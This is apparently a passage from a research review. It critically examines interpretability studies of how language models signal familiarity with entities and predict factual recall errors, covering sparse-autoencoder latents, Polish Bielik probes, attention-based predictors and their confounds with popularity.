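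The upper-layer heads that extract a subject's attributes attended less to unknown subjects than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" latent's direction at the last token of a known subject's name also lowered that attention, and adding the "known" direction to an unknown subject raised it. In each model, the researchers compared the top latent with ten random latents. The "known" latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents in each Gemma model and 7 of the ten in Llama. The "unknown" latent lowered it significantly more than 9 of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only 1 of the ten in Gemma 2 9B.

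### Confounds in the labels and the names

Ferrando and colleagues did not match known and unknown subjects on popularity, name length or token frequency. They also discarded borderline subjects, which probably widened the popularity gap, as it does under other labelling rules that drop such cases. They acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes of a subject it does not know, or fail on the few attributes they asked about for a subject it does know.

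The rule is also easier to pass for subjects with more attributes. The dataset lists three attributes for players and six for films. A model that knows nothing about a subject but guesses each attribute correctly 20% of the time would get at least two right 10% of the time with three attributes and 34% of the time with six. The "known" films may therefore include more lucky guesses than the "known" players.

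Misspelt and invented names add another confound, because they change the tokens as well as the identity of the person or thing named. "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" latent, but a detector of odd spellings would also respond to it. The researchers' fantasy names, such as "Quixium alloy" and "the Myroskian Sea", have the same problem because tokenizers break them into unusual pieces. "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown" are better examples, because all their words are common and only the combination is unfamiliar.

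The researchers tested one such explanation, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. If famous names are easier to predict token by token, the latents might simply reflect how predictable the latest token was. On ordinary web text, they correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model gave to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the "known" latent and zero for the "unknown" one, both of which they regard as negligible.

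The zero correlation is evidence against the hypothesis, but the correlation of 0.067 is harder to dismiss. A latent that is off on more than 99% of tokens cannot correlate strongly with something that varies across all of them. For a latent that is simply on or off, the correlation is r = d√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of tokens on which it is on and d is the difference in average predictability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations. The "known" latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, so a correlation of 0.067 implies a d of about 0.9. This conversion is rough because real latents vary in strength, but the tokens that activate the "known" latent may be much more predictable than average. The test also used general text, so it does not show whether the known and unknown names in the dataset differ in predictability.

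### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

A design with three groups of names can separate some of these explanations. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, preprint, July 2026) applies one to four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that follow Polish word formation. The prompt for people was the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence."

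He sorted subjects by fame in advance, without testing the model, so "known" in this study means famous.

Most of his results concern two measures of how widely activity spreads over the neurons of one MLP layer. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, then p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j² is its share of the total, and

IPR = Σ p_i²,  S = −Σ p_i log p_i.

IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. S, the entropy of the neurons' shares of activity, rises as the activity spreads out. The idea behind both is that recall should concentrate activity and guessing should spread it out. Neither measure needs training labels, unlike the ordinary linear probe trained on the activations for comparison. Both were measured at the last token of the name and the last token of the prompt. The main results use the prompt's last token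 because a strange spelling affects activations most at the name itself.

The table gives AUROCs for athletes. The "dispersion" column uses the better of the two measures at the best layer, and the ranges cover the four models. The token-count columns show how well the number of tokens in the name separates the groups by itself. The two smaller models share one tokenizer, and the two larger models share another.

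| Comparison | Dispersion | Probe | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

In permutation tests, Brzezinka shuffled the labels repeatedly and chose the layer again after each shuffle. For famous and invented athletes, 95% of the shuffled results fell below about 0.70 to 0.74. The separation of famous from obscure athletes is far above that level. This comparison uses only real names, and in the larger models name length hardly differs between the groups. Fame can therefore explain the signal, but invented spellings and name length cannot.

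A familiarity signal should not separate obscure athletes from invented ones if the model has seen neither in training, but this one does, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82. The lowest score is no better than the result with shuffled labels, but the probe's scores are clearly higher. The models may have seen some of the obscure names in training, or the activations may partly reflect how natural a name looks. Brzezinka's later study of graded familiarity supports the second explanation. In that study, a classifier given only the letter sequences of the names separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for a probe on the activations.

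The Bielik preprint treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much name form contributes to the main result, but form could contribute more, because famous and invented names can differ in form more than obscure and invented names do. In the smaller models, for example, name length separates famous from invented athletes at 0.68 but obscure from invented ones at only 0.52. The comparison between famous and obscure names is better evidence that form plays a minor part.

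The prompt's wording also affected the results. Questions about cities began with the Polish for "What is", while questions about people began with "Who is". Brzezinka trained a probe on famous and invented subjects in one domain and tested it in another. The AUROC was 0.985 to 0.998 between the three domains of people, but fell as low as 0.637 in comparisons that involved cities. He then repeated the test on cities and writers with a neutral question, "What do you know about X?". A probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models. A probe trained on cities did less well on writers, with AUROCs of 0.978, 0.918, 0.825 and 0.816 from the smallest model to the largest.

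So the wording explains the probes' poor transfer to cities, but only part of their poor transfer from cities. The two worst results came from probes trained on cities and tested on athletes or musicians, and he did not repeat those pairs with the neutral question.

### Right and wrong answers

A signal that separates famous from obscure subjects may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that predict whether an answer is right in Gemma 2B IT, a chat model. They read the activations just before the model began its answer, excluded questions it refused, and searched for the latent whose activation differed most consistently between right and wrong answers. On held-out questions, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

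The word "unknown" fits that latent well, but several things could produce its AUROC. The questions cover films, cities and songs, which may differ in difficulty, and the researchers did not match right and wrong answers on popularity. In Cheang and colleagues' data, correct answers were far more common for the most viewed subjects than for the least viewed, so a latent that tracked only fame could also do well here. The position just before the answer also reflects the model's confidence. The researchers also removed refusals, and the model presumably refused most often when a subject looked unfamiliar, so the remaining wrong answers may be about better-known subjects than usual.

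Brzezinka's famous athletes offer a stricter test because all of them are well known in Poland. He sampled five answers about each athlete and had a language model grade them. When all five had to pass a strict check, the 1.5B model got 0 of 42 athletes right, and the larger models got 2, 10 and 19, in order of size. A softer check that accepted harmless omissions raised the four counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The models often identified the athlete correctly but added an invented title or medal. The 1.5B model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, even though it got none of the famous ones fully right under the strict check.

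He then tested whether the same measures separate right from wrong answers among the 42. The table shows the eight cases with at least eight athletes in each group, using the softer check. The last column gives the probe's AUROC after one random shuffle of the labels.

| Model | Answers that must be right | Wrong / right athletes | Dispersion | Probe | Probe, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.716 | 0.824 | 0.666 |
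| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.677 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.675 |
| 7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.819 |
| 7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.728 |
| 7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 | 0.744 |

In three of the eight cases, the probe did worse than it did on shuffled labels. For the 7B model, requiring four right answers instead of five raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.897. Its best result, 0.929 for the 11B model, comes from a comparison with nine athletes in the wrong-answer group. With groups of 9 and 33, an unrelated measure at one layer has an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of samples. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so chance results below 0.5 also count as separation, and then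 picks the best layer. In the 11B case, the best dispersion result came from layer 1, where the final token has had little chance to collect information about the athlete. That result was no better than the entropy of the first answer token (0.701).

He calls this a mostly negative result and the 0.929 suggestive. Even if the 0.929 held up in a larger sample, popularity could still explain it, because some of the 42 athletes are more famous than others.

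The preprint also reports that semantic entropy predicts correctness where dispersion fails, with AUROCs of 0.776, 0.829 and 0.872 for the 4.5B, 7B and 11B models. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. Under the strict check, the 11B model got 19 famous athletes right. If every answer about an obscure or invented athlete counts as wrong, the wrong answers cover 23 famous athletes and 84 others. A score based only on whether an athlete is famous would then rank each correct answer above 84 of the 107 wrong ones and tie it with the other 23, for an AUROC of (84 + 11.5) / 107 = 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B model. Fame alone would therefore have predicted correctness better than semantic entropy did in all three models, so these figures are not evidence that semantic entropy predicts correctness better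 than dispersion does.

### Steering towards refusal

Ferrando and colleagues used the same directions to steer the model's refusals. They had found the latents in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and applied the directions to the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding a direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. The "unknown" direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of subject, and the "known" direction lowered them slightly. They compared these results with those from ten random latents at the same layer and strength, to check whether any large addition makes the model refuse.

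They also removed the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the model's main activation vector, so that no component could produce it, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than adding the direction, because it shows that the direction affects what the model does without being artificially increased. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce refusals.

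The additions were large, about twice the length of the activation vector, and the response did not simply grow with strength. The unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200, the steered model answered that it had no access to such information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its answer began with a stray word fragment.

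These experiments show that the direction can cause refusals and that the chat model's ordinary refusals partly depend on it, but they don't show what determines the direction's strength when nobody intervenes. The results would look the same if the direction encoded only how rare a name is. Questions that a model cannot answer are mostly about rare names, so training it to decline them would link rarity to refusal. Adding the direction would then cause refusals, and removing it would prevent them. The "known" direction also doesn't supply any knowledge. When the researchers added it to a question about the non-existent Wilson Brown, the model stopped refusing and made up an answer.

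Brzezinka found a larger effect both ways with Gemma-4-12B. He subtracted the average activation for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, then added or removed the resulting direction at layer 30. Moving famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Moving the others towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. As a control, he added random vectors of the same length. These never caused a refusal, but at the strengths where the real direction had its full effect, they garbled every output, so no output could be a refusal. The control is therefore little help in identifying what the direction encodes. It could plausibly be popularity, since he derived the direction from famous and unfamous names.

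A better control would be a direction fitted to subjects who differ in fame but not in whether the model answers correctly about them. Its effect would indicate how many refusals fame alone can cause.

Refusals also depend on the kind of question. In the graded-familiarity dataset, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of questions about cities. In the earlier study, Bielik refused twice in 2,520 answers even though its activations separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what a model recognises, let alone what it knows.

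### Whether the signal rises with popularity

If the signal measures exposure, it should rise steadily from obscure subjects to famous ones. In a pilot with the 336 real names from the Bielik study, the rank correlation between familiarity score and Polish Wikipedia page views averaged 0.75. That figure is probably inflated, because most of the names were either famous or obscure.

Brzezinka's graded study includes subjects of intermediate popularity. It has 1,200 real subjects, spread evenly over ten levels of page views in each of the four domains, and 240 invented names of similar token length. In each of twelve models, he trained a probe to separate the top three levels from the invented names, then correlated the probe's scores with the logarithm of page views among the real subjects only.

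| Model family | Training | Rank correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Mainly Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models with further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The largest Gemma and Qwen models still separated real from invented subjects, at 0.871 and 0.859, but their scores hardly changed between the least and most viewed subjects. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the effect of views stayed near zero in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

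Two comparisons come close to an experiment on exposure. PLLuM-12B is Mistral NeMo with more training on Polish text, and its correlation is 0.277, compared with 0.102 for the original. The correlation is 0.359 for PLLuM-8B and 0.193 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each pair have the same architecture, tokenizer and size, so the further training must account for the increase. PLLuM's developers also instruction-tuned the models, which may have contributed. The sample has only four model families, so the broader pattern across models is weaker evidence than these two pairs.

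The probe's training data included popular names, so its score correlates with popularity partly by construction. This could explain a correlation, but not why the same procedure gives 0.57 in one model and 0.09 in another.

For Bielik, a probe trained on Polish questions kept 98% to 100% of its AUROC when tested on English questions about other subjects, so the wording of the question mattered little. For the two Gemma models, the figure was only 74% to 93%.

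The study is inconsistent about whether the signal predicts errors beyond what page views predict. Brzezinka leaves the question open in one passage, but elsewhere reports that the familiarity score improved predictions of error after he controlled for page views and domain (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B). Qwen3 answered correctly for only 7 of 240 subjects, which is too few for much confidence in its result.

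He also reports that, on Bielik, using the probe to decide which questions to answer worked better than using page views alone, with scores of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views. The score is the average error rate over all possible shares of questions answered, so lower is better, and the numbers as printed contradict his claim.

Even a sound result showing that an internal score improves on page views would not settle whether the score reflects more than popularity, because the score may just measure exposure more accurately. Page views on Polish Wikipedia over the past year are a rough proxy for what a model read during training.

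### How training frequency appears inside a model

Studies of models with public training data avoid that problem by counting names directly. Merullo and colleagues found that co-occurrence counts were linked to the linear map from subject to object at every stage of training, and they conclude that the strength of such linear representations carries information about the training text. Exposure therefore changes how a model stores a fact, as well as whether it can recall it. Cheang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent names also produced longer vectors, so even a measure as crude as vector length can reflect exposure.

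A model can also use frequency to answer correctly without knowing the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often each country's name and aliases have appeared in the training data by each saved checkpoint. Log frequency correlates with log area at r = 0.62. If both logarithms are roughly normally distributed, a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one is right about 71% of the time. Frequency is part of how the model answers such questions, so matching on it would remove some of the process under study. For most questions about birthplaces or directors, the subject's frequency offers no such shortcut.

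Mozafari and colleagues asked two OLMo models to pick the more popular subject from pairs, turned the answers into a ranking, and compared it with how often each subject appeared in the training text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the training counts, against 0.755 for Wikipedia page views. Among the rarest subjects, the correlation was 0.308 for the model's ranking and 0.101 for page views. The model's answers therefore reflect how often a name appeared in its training text, and for rare names they do so better than page views. The study did not examine activations, so it does not show whether a latent like the one Ferrando and colleagues described produces those answers.

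### Popularity as a nuisance or as the thing represented

If a familiarity signal correlates with popularity, popularity may be a confound that makes it look as if the model can tell whether it knows a fact. Alternatively, the model may represent how familiar a subject is, in which case we would expect a working signal to correlate with popularity.

The evidence better supports the second reading, that the signal follows what the model probably read and not how famous the subject is in the world. The latents mostly marked songs from after the training cutoff as unfamiliar, however popular the songs may have been. More training on Polish text strengthened the link between the signal and the popularity of Polish subjects. The two Gemma 4 models gave fully correct answers for only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes. In these models, the signal separated famous from invented names less well for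 athletes and musicians, whose fame is mostly local, than for cities and writers.

The weak correlations in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are the main problem for this interpretation. Their activations may reflect only whether a name occurs in the training text, not how often, or Polish page views may be a poor measure of how often names occur in that text. Counting the names in the training text could show which explanation is right, but neither company has published it.

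The evidence is poor for the narrower claim that the signal indicates whether the model can answer a particular question. The best test so far, on 42 famous athletes, gave inconsistent results. The claim is also doubtful for signals at the subject's last token when the question comes after the name, because the vector there is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about a birthplace or a shoe size. Such a signal can at most predict how many questions about the subject the model will get right.

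A signal that has the same value for every question about a person is limited in how well it can detect errors. Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 questions about one person correctly and 4 of 10 about another, and the signal is higher for the first person. There are 96 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher signal in 48 of these pairs, the lower in 8 and the same in 40. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96 = 0.71, even though the signal ranks the two people correctly.

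If two people appear equally often in a model's training text but the model answers many more questions about one of them, a signal of exposure should be the same for both, while a signal of knowledge should be higher for the one it knows more about. Researchers could run this test on OLMo, because they can count the names in its training text and record its activations. Mozafari and colleagues counted the names, while Ferrando and colleagues and Brzezinka studied activations in models whose training text they could not search.

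## Testing differences in attention and retrieval

Familiarity signals come from the subject's own vector. Known and unknown facts also seem to differ later in recall, in how much the final position attends to the subject and whether the right answer appears in the middle layers before the model writes anything. The main studies of these steps compared right answers with wrong ones without controlling for the subjects' popularity.

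### Attention to the subject

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a question as a set of constraints on the answer. For the question of when the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, the only constraint is the player's name, so the tokens of interest are the subject tokens. The paper measures how strongly the last position of the prompt attends to those tokens in the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

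SAT Probe is a logistic regression on attention weights. For each attention head in each layer, it uses the largest weight on any token of the name, which gives 1,024 inputs for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 70B model. Using only the last token would miss cases such as Kelly Oubre Jr., where the model attends mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". The predictor has no access to the model's internal vectors or its output.

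The study's ten datasets contain over 40,000 prompts. Four come from Wikidata and ask for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players, the founding years of 8,825 football teams, the directors of 12,197 films and the performers of 2,813 songs. Each uses a single template, so a probe's success within one set can't come from differences in relation or wording. Three smaller sets come from CounterFact, and three more ask for something that meets two constraints, such as a book by a given author from a given period.

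They measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia editions and sister sites that its Wikidata entry links to (its site links). The table gives the share of correct answers and the AUROC of each predictor of correctness.

| Questions | Model | Share right | Popularity | Attention | Confidence | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 7B | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
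| Players | 70B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Teams | 7B | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Teams | 70B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Films | 7B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Films | 70B | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Songs | 7B | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Songs | 70B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Attention did better than popularity in every row, though by only 0.01 for teams in the 70B model. Confidence did better than attention in every row, and adding attention to confidence usually changed little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues never combined popularity with attention, so these results don't show whether attention predicts anything that popularity misses.

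Attention looked better on CounterFact, for which the paper had no popularity figures. For questions about a person's mother tongue, it reached 0.98 in the 7B model, against 0.89 for confidence. That is surprisingly high, given that the model gets 48% of the questions right. This may be because CounterFact phrases each relation in several ways. If Llama 2 rarely continues one wording with the reference answer, most prompts in that wording will count as errors, and the wording will also change the attention weights. Results broken down by wording would show whether this is the cause, but the paper doesn't include them.

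One dataset has no famous or obscure subjects. Its prompts ask for a word that starts with one letter and ends with another. Attention predicted success with an AUROC of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.77 in the three models, slightly above confidence each time, so it can predict success where fame plays no part. But some letters are harder than others (few English words end in "j", for example), and a probe could learn which ones. The training and test sets share no pairs of letters, but both use the same 26 letters.

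### The same weights predict popularity

The researchers also trained a linear regression on the attention weights to predict how many site links a basketball player has. On held-out players, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three models. A probe for correctness uses the same weights, so it can succeed by estimating popularity.

This correlation covers only the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, because the researchers found little signal among the rest. The 7B model got about 11,200 of the 13,631 players wrong, so at least 64% of its errors are on players outside that group. We don't know how well attention tracks exposure for those players.

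Attention may outperform popularity in the table only because it measures training exposure better than site links do. Suppose that correctness depends only on exposure, attention reflects exposure perfectly, and all the scores are roughly normally distributed. For players in the 7B model, the AUROCs of 0.81 for attention and 0.74 for popularity would then imply a correlation of about 0.77 between site links and exposure. That is plausible, since Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between page views and training counts for people. The implied correlation is about 0.65 for films in the 7B model and 0.53 for songs in the 70B model.

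For films in the 70B model it is only 0.21. Exposure alone could explain attention there only if site links were almost unrelated to exposure, so attention probably reflects something else as well. That may not be knowledge of the director, because the model gets only 14% of the films wrong, and some of those errors may come from remakes that share a title or from reference answers that list only one of two directors.

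Name length could also contribute, because obscure names tend to have more tokens. When a head spreads its attention evenly, a longer name gets a larger total share, but the largest weight on any one token falls, for example from 12.5% in an eight-token prompt to 9.1% in an eleven-token one. Taking the maximum could therefore make attention to obscure subjects look weaker than it is.

The researchers' comparison between model sizes is better evidence against a pure popularity effect. They plotted attention in a smaller model against attention in a larger one for the same questions about players. Where the larger model attended relatively more to the name, it was often the only one of the two to answer correctly. The player's fame is the same for both models, and so is their exposure, because Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on the same text. This suggests that attention depends on what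 a model has learned from its exposure. Attention may still depend on how much the model has learned about the player in general, because the researchers asked only one question about each player.

They also trained one probe on a mixture of all the single-fact datasets. They describe it as better than popularity, but for football teams in the 70B model it scored 0.71 and popularity scored 0.76. Part of what the separate probes learned therefore seems specific to each kind of question.

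### Popular questions with less attention

In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) grouped questions by popularity instead of correctness. They tested five Llama 2 models on PopQA questions and defined a question's popularity as the average page views of its subject and its answer. For each relation, they compared the 50 most popular questions with the 50 least popular. They asked every question in ten wordings, each time after 16 worked examples.

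Their first measure shows how early the right answer forms. They applied the logit lens after each layer and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution that puts all its probability on the first token of the right answer. With such a target, the divergence reduces to

D = −log p(right answer's first token),

so it is 4.6 when the right token has a probability of 0.01 and 0.7 when it has a probability of 0.5. The divergence fell in earlier layers for popular questions than for unpopular ones. In the 7B model, the distributions approached the target at about layers 10 to 15 of 32.

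A researcher who compared known with unknown facts on this measure would expect the same pattern, because known facts are mostly popular. But Bajpai and colleagues did not separate correct from incorrect answers, so their popular batch presumably contains more correct answers. They also count the answer's page views toward popularity, and a famous answer may be a likely completion whoever the question is about.

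Attention to the important tokens was lower for popular questions than for unpopular ones, mostly in the middle layers. This is the opposite of what *Attention Satisfies* would suggest. Bajpai and colleagues interpret the lower attention as the model neglecting the details of familiar questions.

The two studies measure different things, so both results may be correct. Bajpai and colleagues average the weights over all heads, including those with no role in recall, and then take the largest value over the subject tokens and the words that express the relation. In a question about the capital of Ireland, the largest value may fall on "capital". The 16 examples in the prompt also draw attention away from the name. In *Attention Satisfies*, the regression on popularity can give a head a negative coefficient, so a high correlation doesn't mean that popular names get more attention overall.

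Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured the attention contribution, which is the length of the vector that a head adds to the final position from a given token. It depends on both the attention weight and the size of what the head copies. For example, a famous name with a weight of 0.10 and a copied vector of length 8 contributes 0.8, while an obscure name with a weight of 0.15 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.6. The famous name contributes more despite receiving less attention. In their plots, a larger total contribution from the player's name went with higher accuracy.

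If popular subjects do get less attention, an unmatched comparison can also hide a real difference. Suppose the average attention weight for popular subjects is 0.30 when the answer is right and 0.20 when it is wrong, and for obscure subjects it is 0.50 when the answer is right and 0.40 when it is wrong. The average is then 0.10 higher for right answers at either popularity level. But if 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones concern popular subjects, the overall average is 0.34 for right answers and 0.36 for wrong ones, so the difference changes sign.

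Their figures need some caution because, as they note, the 70B model's attention scores for occupations and screenwriters include a placeholder value of −1 from the code. They also report that answers to popular questions vary more between wordings, at least for questions about screenwriters, and treat this as a sign of internal strain. A floor effect could produce the same result, since a model that gets an obscure question wrong in all ten wordings shows no variation, while one that gets a popular question right in half of them varies as much as possible. Calderon and colleagues, who tested much newer models, found that rephrasing a question made no detectable difference to performance.

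### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

Yu and colleagues tried to find the step at which recall goes wrong. They ran about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel, a collection of facts in several wordings, on Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B. Their list of relations adds up to 9,543 entries, so the queries probably cover about 9,500 facts in roughly eight wordings each and are far from independent.

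They counted an answer as wrong if the model's most probable capitalised token did not begin the true answer. They also dropped queries where none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised, which left 32,000 to 51,000 queries per model.

To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token in every layer and recorded the best rank that the true answer reached. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it, and called the error a failed extraction. Otherwise, they called it a failed enrichment. The cutoff is rank 320 for Llama 2 and 502 for the other two models.

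| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from failed enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The rule is easy to meet by chance, because the answer needs to reach the top 1% in only one layer. If its rank were random and independent in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, it would do so for 1 − 0.99²⁸ = 25% of the queries, not far below GPT-J's actual 32.7%. Layers aren't independent, and common answers such as "English" probably rank high for many subjects, so the true chance level could be lower or higher than 25%. A better baseline would be how often the same answer reaches the top 1% for unrelated subjects.

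Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more failed enrichment because it has less general knowledge than newer models. But Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and answer about the same share of queries correctly. The difference between 30% and 67% may instead come from how well the logit lens decodes each model's MLP outputs.

Some of the completions counted as errors are correct or reasonable. In one of the paper's examples of failed extraction, the model completes "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", and the reference answer is "Germany". Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model is right. When the model is right and the reference is wrong, the reference may still be a place closely connected with the person and so rank high in the subject vector, in which case the example is classified as failed extraction. In another example, the model completes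 "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", which is a reasonable continuation of an ambiguous prompt.

They then averaged the internal measures over each group. The early and middle MLPs had plenty of information about the true answer for right answers and failed extractions, and much less for failed enrichments. The lower amount for failed enrichments follows largely from the sorting rule, which defines them by a low rank of the true answer in those same MLP outputs.

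### The patching test

A causal test avoids that circularity. For each wrong answer, Yu and colleagues computed

y = log [p(wrong answer) / p(true answer)],

which is positive when the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and kept only the noise that, in their words, made the model "truthful". They then copied single activations between the original run and the noisy run and measured the change in y. For failed enrichments, the largest effects came from early MLPs at the subject, and for failed extractions, from late attention at the last position.

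The noise they kept did not necessarily make the model prefer the true answer. The main text's rule, y < 1, allows the wrong answer to be up to 2.7 times as probable as the true one. According to the appendix, they kept ten noise samples per query that lowered y by any amount, as 71.1% of samples did. This noise reduced the average y from 11.7 to 2.3, so the wrong answer went from about 120,000 times as probable as the true one to about ten times. The main text and appendix also give different noise strengths, and the paper is inconsistent about which run the copied activation comes from.

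Adding noise to the subject mostly removes information about who or what the question concerns, so a wrong answer that depended on the subject loses its lead. The test can therefore locate the activations that carry the subject's support for the wrong answer. The noisy run isn't an example of successful recall, because noise does not give the model the missing fact. Keeping only noise that lowers y also ensures an improvement to explain by patching.

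### What separates the two kinds of error

The researchers compared four other features, averaged over the three models, to check that the two categories differ outside the model's layers. One of these, association, is the inner product of the input embeddings of the subject and an answer.

| Feature | Failed enrichment | Failed extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject and true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
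| Association of subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that leave the wrong answer ahead | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 4.54 | 4.76 |

They write that the model is less certain when enrichment fails, which would fit earlier findings that missing knowledge brings uncertainty. But their table shows lower entropy for failed enrichment, which means the model is more certain. Either the sentence or the figures must be wrong, and nothing else in the paper shows which. The difference in entropy is small, and they give no error bars.

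The first two rows suggest a popularity difference. The researchers describe the subjects of failed enrichments as relatively unknown, but they did not measure popularity or control for it when comparing right answers with wrong ones, or the two kinds of error with each other. A weak association could mean that the model has learned little about the link between this subject and this answer, or that it has learned little about the subject in general. A popularity difference would match the one Cheang and colleagues found for unassociated errors.

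A model that gets a fact about an obscure subject wrong may still have stored it, since Calderon and colleagues found that popularity mostly affects recall. They expect a more direct measure of training exposure to strengthen that pattern. But they tested only the models' answers, and a model might fail to recall a stored fact either because the fact doesn't reach the subject vector or because the model doesn't extract it from there. A recall failure in their sense could therefore fall into either of Yu and colleagues' categories.

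### What matched reruns would need

The first test of attention needs no new data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had site links for all four Wikidata sets, so someone could train one classifier to predict correct answers from site links, name length and confidence, train a second that also uses attention weights, and compare the two on held-out subjects. The 7B model answered about 2,450 of the player questions correctly and the 70B model about 9,000, so correct and incorrect answers could be matched within narrow bands of popularity. The result would still depend on site links as a proxy for how often a subject appears in the training data, unless someone repeated the test on OLMo or Pythia with direct counts.

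*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) contains a useful model for handling length. It compares attention to a false claim in a prompt between right and wrong answers in ten models, and fits

attention share = a + b × wrong + c × number of tokens in the claim

for each model, so that b is the gap at equal length. A study of factual recall could add exposure as a third term. It would also need to check where the attention goes. In an example from *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the annotated subject is "World Serpent", but the model attends to its other name, "Jörmungandr", elsewhere in the text. Someone who measured only the annotated words would conclude that the model had ignored the subject.

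No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the SAT Probe comparison on subjects matched for popularity. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found a similar gap in attention, which averaged 0.60 to 0.65 on hand-marked constraint tokens in correct runs and 0.42 to 0.46 in incorrect ones, but presents it only as a correlation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) comes nearer to controlling exposure because it compares attention to people's names in models trained on new facts with attention in a model trained only on facts already known. This shows how training changes attention across models, but it does not compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar people.

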